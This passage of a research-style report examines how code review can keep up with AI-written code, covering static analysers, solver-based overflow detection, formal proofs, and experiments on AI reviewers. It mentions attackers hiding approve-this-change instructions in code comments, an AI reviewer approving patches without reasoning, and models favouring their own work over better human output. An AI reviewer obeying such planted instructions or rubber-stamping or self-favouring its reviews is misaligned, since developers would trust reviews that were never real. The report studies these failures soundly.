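| Vulnerable samples missed | 26 | 18 |
| Secure samples flagged | 7 | 19 |

Semgrep caught more flaws but raised nearly three times as many false alarms. Each tool missed almost half of the vulnerable samples or more.

The results depend heavily on the kind of flaw. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit on code from three benchmarks. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three models in the study, and includes only programs that performed their intended task.

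| Benchmark | Programs that were insecure | Insecure programs flagged | Flagged programs that were insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus: many flaws without a telltale pattern | 62% | 4% | 75% |
| BaxBench: web applications, tested with real attacks | 41% | 32% | 39% |
| RiskyPy: tasks chosen because tools flag the solutions | 46% | 94% | 48% |

On BaxBench, a flagged program was no more likely to be insecure than any other. On RiskyPy, the tools caught nearly everything, but only by flagging about 90% of all programs.

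Even experts may disagree about which programs are secure. Lunghi and colleagues used an AI judge for RiskyPy and checked it against two software engineers, who each labelled the same 50 programs. One engineer considered 30 of them secure and the other 17.

### How false alarms use up reviewing time

Suppose a team submits 136 changes a week, four of which contain a security flaw. Semgrep, at its error rates in the hand-checked study, would flag two of the four flawed changes and about 42 of the 132 others. If a person needs ten minutes to dismiss each false alarm, this takes seven hours a week. A reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour could read 2,100 lines of code in that time.

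About half of Semgrep's flags were correct in the study, but only one in 22 is correct here because so few of the changes contain a flaw. A real team would probably see fewer alarms, since the study used code that was prone to security problems and most changes are not. The team could turn off the rules that raise the most false alarms, but it would then miss the flaws those rules catch. If it leaves them on, developers may stop taking the warnings seriously, which Lunghi and colleagues note is a common response.

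Sending the warnings to the agent instead would save people's time. When Surikov had Claude models repair their own code, warnings fell by an average of 57% if the models were given the tools' findings and 42% if they were given only another model's comments. But fewer warnings may not mean safer code. In all 12 of Lunghi and colleagues' comparisons on RiskyPy, models guided by a tool wrote significantly more programs that worked and triggered no warnings, but security improved significantly in only two, according to the AI judge.

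Their own method runs Semgrep after every line the model writes. When Semgrep raises a warning, the system deletes the flagged line, adds the warning to the model's instructions and lets the model continue. On RiskyPy, this raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own work, without any tool, did almost as well (63.5%), but the model had to generate about ten times as much text.

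### Solving for an input that breaks the program

Some faults depend on arithmetic, which pattern matching and data tracing handle badly. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) looked for such faults with Z3. This solver takes a formula with unknown values and either finds values that make it true or shows that none exist.

In C, a program might reserve space for n four-byte numbers with `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`. If the computer multiplies with 32-bit numbers, any result above 4,294,967,295 starts again from zero. Blain and Noiseux's tool uses the Z3 solver to check whether any n makes the result smaller than n itself. Z3 can return n = 2^30 + 1, for which the multiplication gives 4 instead of 4,294,967,300. The program then has room for one number but tries to store over a billion, so it overwrites other memory.

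The tool found a possible vulnerability in 55.8% of 3,500 programs written by seven models, and for 1,055 of the findings Z3 produced a value that would trigger the vulnerability. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are well behind the current best, and all the tasks were security-sensitive, so the percentage is a poor guide to today's agents.

In a smaller set of 250 programs, Z3 had supplied values that would break the code for 90 findings. Six standard tools, including Semgrep and CodeQL, caught two of the 90, and CodeQL caught neither. The tools flagged those two only because the code also contained another risky command.

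That comparison favours Blain and Noiseux's own product because it tests the other tools only on flaws that theirs had found. A breaking value also proves only that the formula can go wrong. On most current computers, the program would do this multiplication with 64-bit numbers, so the value above would cause no overflow. Blain and Noiseux tried to exploit seven of their findings and succeeded with six.

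### Proofs that cover every input

Formal verification needs a program, a specification and a proof that the program always meets the specification. For the vacation function, the specification might require that after any successful booking, the balance is at least zero and no higher than before. The original function breaks this rule when someone books −5 days, so no valid proof exists. Once the function also rejects numbers below 1, a proof is possible, and it covers every employee and every number of days.

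A small program, the proof checker, checks each step of a proof, so people don't have to read it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proofs are an ideal task for language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

Until recently, writing proofs took too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel (the core that controls a computer's hardware) with about 10,000 lines of C code, took roughly 20 person-years. Such proofs seem to be worth the effort, and the seL4 project cites CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof, as evidence. By early 2011, researchers had spent about six years of processor time trying to make CompCert's development version produce wrong code, without success. They had found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

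In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal verification company. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes widely used software. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to the library and reveals whether anything breaks, so it already implies a specification that no input should break anything.

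EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 fuzz-test programs. Each proof shows that, for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing could not establish this, because even a 100-byte file has more possible contents than there are atoms in the observable universe.

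*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 300 years of full-time work to read them. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), while writing the proofs Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the memory reserved for them.

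The seL4 proof took far more work, at 20 person-years, but it shows that the kernel does what its specification describes. Most of Claude's proofs show only that a library doesn't break, so a library that always returned the wrong answer could still pass. The ZIP importer described earlier could pass too, since it exits normally after replacing the company's login page with an attacker's code. OpenNET adds that Claude proved one result closer to seL4's, that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard.

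*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used agents to verify the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents proved security properties as well as the absence of crashes, such as that an attacker who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages. The 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, made up of the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. Reading those 26,000 lines at 300 lines an hour would take about 87 hours, although a line of specification probably needs more thought than a line of code.

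### What people still have to check

#### Whether the specification says what they want

If the specification for the vacation function required only that the balance never fall below zero, the original function would pass despite its flaw. It blocks bookings that exceed the balance, and a booking of −5 days only raises the balance. The checker would accept the proof, and a reviewer who saw the word "verified" might not examine the function further.

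*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI-written proofs establish very little. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 solve simple programming problems in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, following another team's method. On one benchmark, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no condition that the result had to meet, so the verifier confirmed only basic properties, such as that the program would finish. Only 1.9% tied the result to a separate specification. The researchers caution that a condition without such a tie can still be meaningful, and that the other team's method did not call for one.

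A specification can be too weak to rule out an incorrect program. For example, a program may be meant to return the largest number in a list, while its specification requires only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, even though it gives the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7.

Their own system, which also writes the specifications, rejects programs that aren't linked to one. On two sets of problems, 11% and 15% of the programs it accepted still failed hidden tests. Specifications can also cover too little. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a model wrote "less than" where it should have written "less than or equal to", which excluded a valid input. A proof based on that specification would not apply to that input.

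#### Whether the assumptions hold

Every proof relies on a model of the computer. Coopersmith (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, a message to a security mailing list, points out that formal proofs gave no protection from Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws that let programs read data they should not have been able to. The proofs did not rule out these flaws because processors did not behave as the models assumed.

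The proofs by Anthropic and Theorem assume a RISC-V processor, but most servers use x86 chips. A company that runs the libraries on x86 has to trust that the compiler produces equally safe code for those chips. Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 is much harder to model, and presents what may be the first published proof of a complete x86 program running on Linux.

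#### Whether the proof covers the rest of the system

The compression library lean-zip comes with a proof that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A Claude agent then ran the library on more than 105 million unusual inputs, as kirancodes.me describes. It found no memory errors in the library's own code. It did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered, according to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). One was in the runtime, the supporting software that every program written in the Lean language depends on.

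The theorem also applies only to data that the library itself compressed. An attacker would send a file made some other way, so a reviewer would need to check that another theorem covers such files.

### When a specification is quicker to read than the code

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but experience with AI-written specifications supports their argument.

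Reading the specification instead of the code saves the most time when a short rule covers a lot of code. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a one-sentence payment rule for a blockchain: any transaction the system accepts must be able to cover its fees when it runs. Proving it by hand still took four person-weeks in 2025, though the company now expects that agents could do more than 95% of that proof. The saving in reading is smaller for seL4, whose simplest specification has about 3,000 lines, compared with 10,000 lines of code.

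A specification also has to stay the same long enough to save more time than it took to check. Suppose a 200-line specification takes four hours to check, and a typical change of 260 lines takes about 50 minutes to read. If the proof covers everything a reader would otherwise have looked for, the specification saves time from the fifth change onward. But if every change alters what the program should do, someone has to review a new part of the specification each time. New features require the same review, and they are also where tests are least able to replace reading.

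GitHub and Microsoft Research are trying this approach in a prototype. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) describes a workflow in which a team reviews and approves a plan, the agent writes the code and a proof, and people read only a short summary before merging. Tests cover whatever the agent can't prove. GitHub Next has not yet measured how much review time this saves.

Fewer people can read a specification in Lean or Rocq, two languages for writing proofs, than can read Python. A company that moves its reviewing from code to specifications may need fewer hours of reading but have only one or two people who can do it. A plain-language specification is easier to check but may leave things out. For example, anyone at the company can approve the rule that customers may download only their own invoices, but the rule omits accountants, who need to see every invoice, support staff, who need access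 while a complaint is open, and parent companies, which need the invoices they pay for their subsidiaries. Each exception makes the specification longer, and the people who know about the exceptions may not be programmers.

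## Whether AI reviewers can supply the missing capacity

Most new features arrive without a specification that covers the exceptions, so someone still has to read the code to judge them. An AI reviewer can do this at any hour and in almost any volume. The most expensive setting Shen and colleagues tested cost 12 cents a review and usually took less than a minute. If a team could safely merge changes on an AI reviewer's verdict alone, review capacity would no longer limit how much code it could release.

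### The argument for replacing human reviewers

Monperrus argues that agents are already good enough to review routine changes. They can look for defects across the whole program, run the tests, and check naming and style. They can also write an explanation of each merged change, which Monperrus expects to spread knowledge more reliably than a busy colleague's comments.

The paper calls the usual arrangement, in which agents write code and people review it, a dead end. A person reading a diff has trouble finding a subtle error in plausible code, and the review queue grows as fast as the agents work. As AI reviewers improve, there are fewer faults that only a person would catch, but a person's time costs as much as before.

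Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review each change and call in a person when the agent is uncertain or the change crosses a set risk threshold. People would review the high-risk, novel and regulated changes mentioned earlier, as well as any change whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given. That last category could include a lot of ordinary work, such as the invoice download described earlier, because an agent may not ask about a rule it hasn't been given.

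The paper also answers several objections:

- AI reviewers may miss defects. Monperrus suggests requiring agreement between several agents that use different models and instructions, and training reviewers to admit when they don't know.
- A model may overlook the same vulnerabilities when reviewing that it creates when writing. The proposed remedy is a separate model that specialises in security.
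- An attacker could hide an instruction to approve the change in a code comment. Monperrus concedes that nobody has fully solved this problem, which human reviewers don't have.

#### Which premises have evidence

The claim that human review doesn't scale has the best support. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, code changes waited longer for a reviewer even though the firms had moved people into review.

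The evidence on whether human review gives any real assurance is mixed. Most reviewers in Braz and colleagues' 2022 experiment missed the planted vulnerabilities when nobody had told them to look for any. But reviewers at the firms Chen and Stratton studied asked for revisions to about a quarter of changes, so they were not simply approving everything. Agarwal and colleagues also found that public projects had become less willing to merge agents' work without reading it.

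AI reviewers don't yet seem to serve every purpose of review. Zhong and colleagues found that more than 95% of AI reviewers' comments suggested improvements or reported defects, so very few asked questions, offered explanations or gave advice about tests. Monperrus accepts that teams could lose informal conversations about the code and recommends pair programming and mentoring instead. Both would take time from the experienced people who now do the reviewing.

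The paper relies partly on agents' high SWE-bench scores as evidence that they can find defects, but that benchmark tests whether agents can write patches, not whether they can recognise wrong ones.

### How many wrong patches AI reviewers accept

Shen and colleagues tested this directly with 90 agent-written patches for Django. All had passed the benchmark's original tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, most of them for failing the stronger SWE-ABS tests.

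Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, each reviewed every patch three times, at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers had the problem report and Django's code, and could run commands and write their own tests. They had no internet access and could not see the official fix. They were told to reject a patch only if it left a requirement unmet or had a functional defect that mattered.

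| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | 2.7 cents |
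| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | 0.8 cents |

Every model accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low, but none accepted fewer than 45% of them at any setting. Opus hardly improved beyond medium effort. Only the Opus experiment followed a preregistered plan, so the results for the smaller models are more tentative.

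AI reviewers can also approve changes without inspecting them properly. At low effort, Opus skipped its reasoning step in 18 of the 90 reviews. It approved all 18 patches, six of which were wrong.

#### Whether the wrong patches were really wrong

The researchers originally labelled 60 patches wrong and 30 correct. After the reviews, they rechecked all 90 labels against written rules and changed 11. Eight changed from wrong to correct, as described earlier. The other three changed from correct to wrong because the patches failed on an input that the official fix handles but no test had tried.

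Correcting labels after seeing the verdicts can favour the reviewer, and the correction made Opus look better. At high effort, Opus accepted 55% of the wrong patches under the original labels and 45% under the corrected ones. It did better at high effort than at low under both sets of labels.

The 32 disputed patches described earlier matter more, because the problem reports may not have required the behaviour that the patches lacked. At medium effort, Opus accepted 17 of the 32, but only one of the six patches that clearly failed to meet the requirements in their reports.

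Excluding the 32 disputed patches lowers Opus's false acceptance rate at medium effort from 47% to 39% (9 of 23) and leaves too small a sample to show that more effort helps. If those patches instead count as correct, the 15 that Opus rejected become false alarms, and its false alarm rate rises from 6% to 25%. Some of those 15 may have had other faults, but making the labels stricter or looser can't by itself make Opus look accurate on both measures.

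#### How far to trust the experiment

Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that has an AI reviewer check every change before it goes through, and Zhang is a member of the project. The main finding does not favor such tools, so their involvement probably doesn't explain it.

The use of AI in the analysis is a bigger concern. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the analysis scripts, calculated the statistics and drafted the paper. It also judged which problem reports required the tested behaviour, so one of the models under test helped decide how serious its own mistakes were. The authors reviewed the analysis and published most of the data, but nobody independently checked those judgements.

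The results cover one project, Django, and one family of models, and they do not include Claude Fable 5.2. Django is also unusually familiar to these models. When Opus appeared to recall the official fix, it accepted 71% of wrong patches, compared with 46% in its other reviews. It may have compared patches with that fix instead of checking them against the report, or those patches may have been harder to judge. Its error rate on a company's private code could be quite different.

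### What an AI reviewer does to the share of wrong patches

An AI reviewer that accepts nearly half of the wrong patches can still be useful, because it rejects the rest. If a share w of incoming patches is wrong, b is the false acceptance rate and a is the false alarm rate, then:

wrong share among accepted patches = wb / (wb + (1 − w)(1 − a))

The top of the fraction counts the wrong patches that get through, and the bottom counts everything that gets through. Shen and colleagues set w at 0.167, the share of Django patches that pass the original tests but fail the stronger ones. For Opus at medium effort, b is 0.473 and a is 0.057:

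(0.167 × 0.473) / (0.167 × 0.473 + 0.833 × 0.943) ≈ 0.091

The reviewer lowers the share of wrong patches by a little under half, from 16.7% to 9.1%. Across the nine settings, the resulting share ranges from 8.8% for Opus at high effort to 14.3% for Haiku at low effort.

If a team receives 1,000 such patches and a person needs ten minutes to check each one, checking them all would take 167 hours. If Opus reviews them first, it rejects 136, of which 88 are wrong and 48 are correct. Checking only those takes about 23 hours, so the team can handle about seven times as many patches in the same time. But 79 wrong patches go into the software without a person having read them.

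Human reviewers might do better or worse than that. If they caught half of the 167 wrong patches, they would miss about 83, slightly more than Opus. Nobody gave these patches to human reviewers, so the experiment does not test Monperrus's claim that people add little.

More output can cancel out the benefit of an AI reviewer. If the agents write about twice as many patches, the team merges as many wrong ones as it would have before, without the reviewer. If they write eight times as many, it merges almost four times that number.

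### Why a second AI reviewer adds less than expected

Monperrus's main answer to missed defects is to use several reviewers, which works well if they miss different defects. If one reviewer misses 47% of wrong patches, another misses 51%, and their mistakes are independent, only 24% of wrong patches (0.47 × 0.51) get past both.

In Shen and colleagues' experiment, Opus at medium effort caught 29 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort caught 27. They both caught 22 of these patches, so together they caught 34 and missed 21. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have missed about 13.

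| | Wrong patches missed (of 55) | Wrong share among accepted patches |
|---|---|---|
| Opus alone | 26 | 9.1% |
| Opus and Haiku, if their mistakes were unrelated | about 13 | about 5% |
| Opus and Haiku, as measured | 21 | about 8% |

The last column assumes that the team rejects a patch if either reviewer does. The team would then also reject between four and six of the 35 correct patches, because a false alarm from either reviewer is enough.

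Reviewers make related mistakes partly because some faults are hard for all of them to detect. Every patch in the experiment had already passed one set of tests, which removed the easiest faults before review. What the reviewers caught varied far more with the patch than with the model or its level of effort. But some of the shared misses may have been disputed patches that both models sensibly accepted, in which case their real mistakes overlap less.

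Asking the same model again probably helps even less. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort, it gave the same verdict on all of them. Models from different companies might have less in common than these three Claude models, but the experiment didn't test any.

#### When the same model writes and reviews the code

The LeadDev survey found that many organisations rely on agents to review code that the same agents wrote. OpenAI's Codex also uses the same underlying model to write and review code. Trębacz and colleagues tested the Codex reviewer on faults that people had already confirmed. It consistently found a larger share of the faults in human-written code than in code written by Codex. Its performance on model-written code also fell faster when it had less computing time. The faults in Codex's code may just have been harder to find, but the model may also have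 repeated misunderstandings from when it wrote the code.

A model may also overrate its own work. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on tasks its staff normally do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work.

The tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) included graphic design and planning research projects. A model judging a research plan has little besides its own taste to go on, whereas a code reviewer can run the program and see it fail. Epoch's result therefore doesn't show how often a model approves its own faulty code, but it is a good reason not to count an agent's opinion of its own change as an independent review.

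### Which comments developers act on

Most AI reviewers don't decide whether a change is merged. They leave comments, and developers choose what to do about them.

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied how developers on 239 public projects responded to comments from CodeRabbit between September 2023 and September 2025. Developers accepted 36% of the comments, rejected 56%, and referred the rest to a colleague. The study covers only the 31,073 comments that someone answered, out of almost 333,000. Some developers may fix a fault without answering and others may ignore the comment, so the acceptance rate for all comments could be higher or lower.

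Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex on 341 Python projects and got a figure almost twice as high. The differences between studies depend heavily on what they count:

| Study | What counts as acting on a comment | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | The project merged code resembling the AI's suggestion | 17% |
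| Lin and colleagues | The developer's reply accepted the suggestion | 36% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changed the code after the comment, at OpenAI | 53% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | A person marked the comment as resolved or said they had fixed the problem | 71% |

The lowest figure leaves out developers who fixed the fault in their own way, and the highest may include people who marked a comment as resolved just to dismiss it. Comparisons within one study are more informative. Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted 57% of the code suggested by human reviewers but only 17% of the code suggested by AI. The gap was almost as wide for suggestions that addressed defects. But developers may feel more obliged to accept suggestions from a colleague who has to approve their change.

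False alarms were a common reason for rejection. About a quarter of the answered comments in Lin and colleagues' study reported a problem that didn't exist. In one case, CodeRabbit warned that a program would request new pages forever, but the server already signaled when to stop. Other comments gave sound but unwanted advice, such as adding thorough error handling to an early prototype. The acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point a month, so current tools may well do better.

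#### Fewer comments or fewer missed faults

OpenAI deliberately has its reviewer make fewer comments. In 2024, OpenAI trained a forerunner, CriticGPT, to point out errors in code. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT influenced their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and did not suit everyday use. The current reviewer can explore the whole codebase and run code, which helped it find more serious faults and raise fewer false alarms.

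Trębacz and colleagues accept that the reviewer will miss some faults in exchange for comments that developers trust, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. They weigh each possible comment as follows:

value = chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment takes five minutes to check, a false alarm wastes another five, and catching the fault now saves an hour. The comment is worth making if it has more than about a 15% chance of being right. If catching the fault saves ten hours, a chance of about 2% is enough. A reviewer that applies the same probability cut-off to every comment will therefore either waste people's time on trivial faults or leave out possible serious ones.

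None of the rates in the table measure missed faults. A reviewer that comments only on obvious mistakes could score very well with developers and still miss most faults. OpenAI reports that fewer merged changes now need bug fixes, which is more relevant, but it gives no figures. It also warns that teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety.

### How much human time AI review saves

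AI comments give human reviewers more to read unless they read less of the code, as some in public projects seem to do. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects before and after AI reviewers arrived. The time to a decision per thousand changed lines fell from 10.4 to 5.9 days in projects that quickly adopted agents as reviewers, and from 8.5 to 6.0 days in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually. It did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on simpler AI reviewers from the start.

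Some of this gain may come from how the study measures time. Agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes, and the study counts a change as twice as fast if it has twice as many lines and the same wait.

The study found no improvement in review quality, but it measured quality by warning signs in the review process rather than by counting faults. The sign that increased most was one reviewer handling at least half of an author's changes. This happens automatically when the same AI reviews everything, so it is weak evidence that reviews got worse.

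More worryingly, people often left the inspection to agents in the faster reviews. When an agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents did the inspection in 75% to 95% of cases, and a person then added one short comment. One reviewer wrote that they could not reproduce the bug but the change looked very reasonable, and the project merged it. A person who approves changes this way saves time but catches little that the AI reviewer missed.

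People could save some of that time and still catch more faults if they read the AI reviewer's comments on changes it has approved. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 wrong patches, but its reviews of 12 of them described the defect that made the patch wrong. If a person had read those comments and rejected the 12 patches, the false acceptance rate would have fallen from 47% to 25%, and the share of wrong patches among those accepted from 9.1% to about 5%. The researchers did not count how often Opus raised similar concerns about correct patches, so we don't know how much extra reading this would take.
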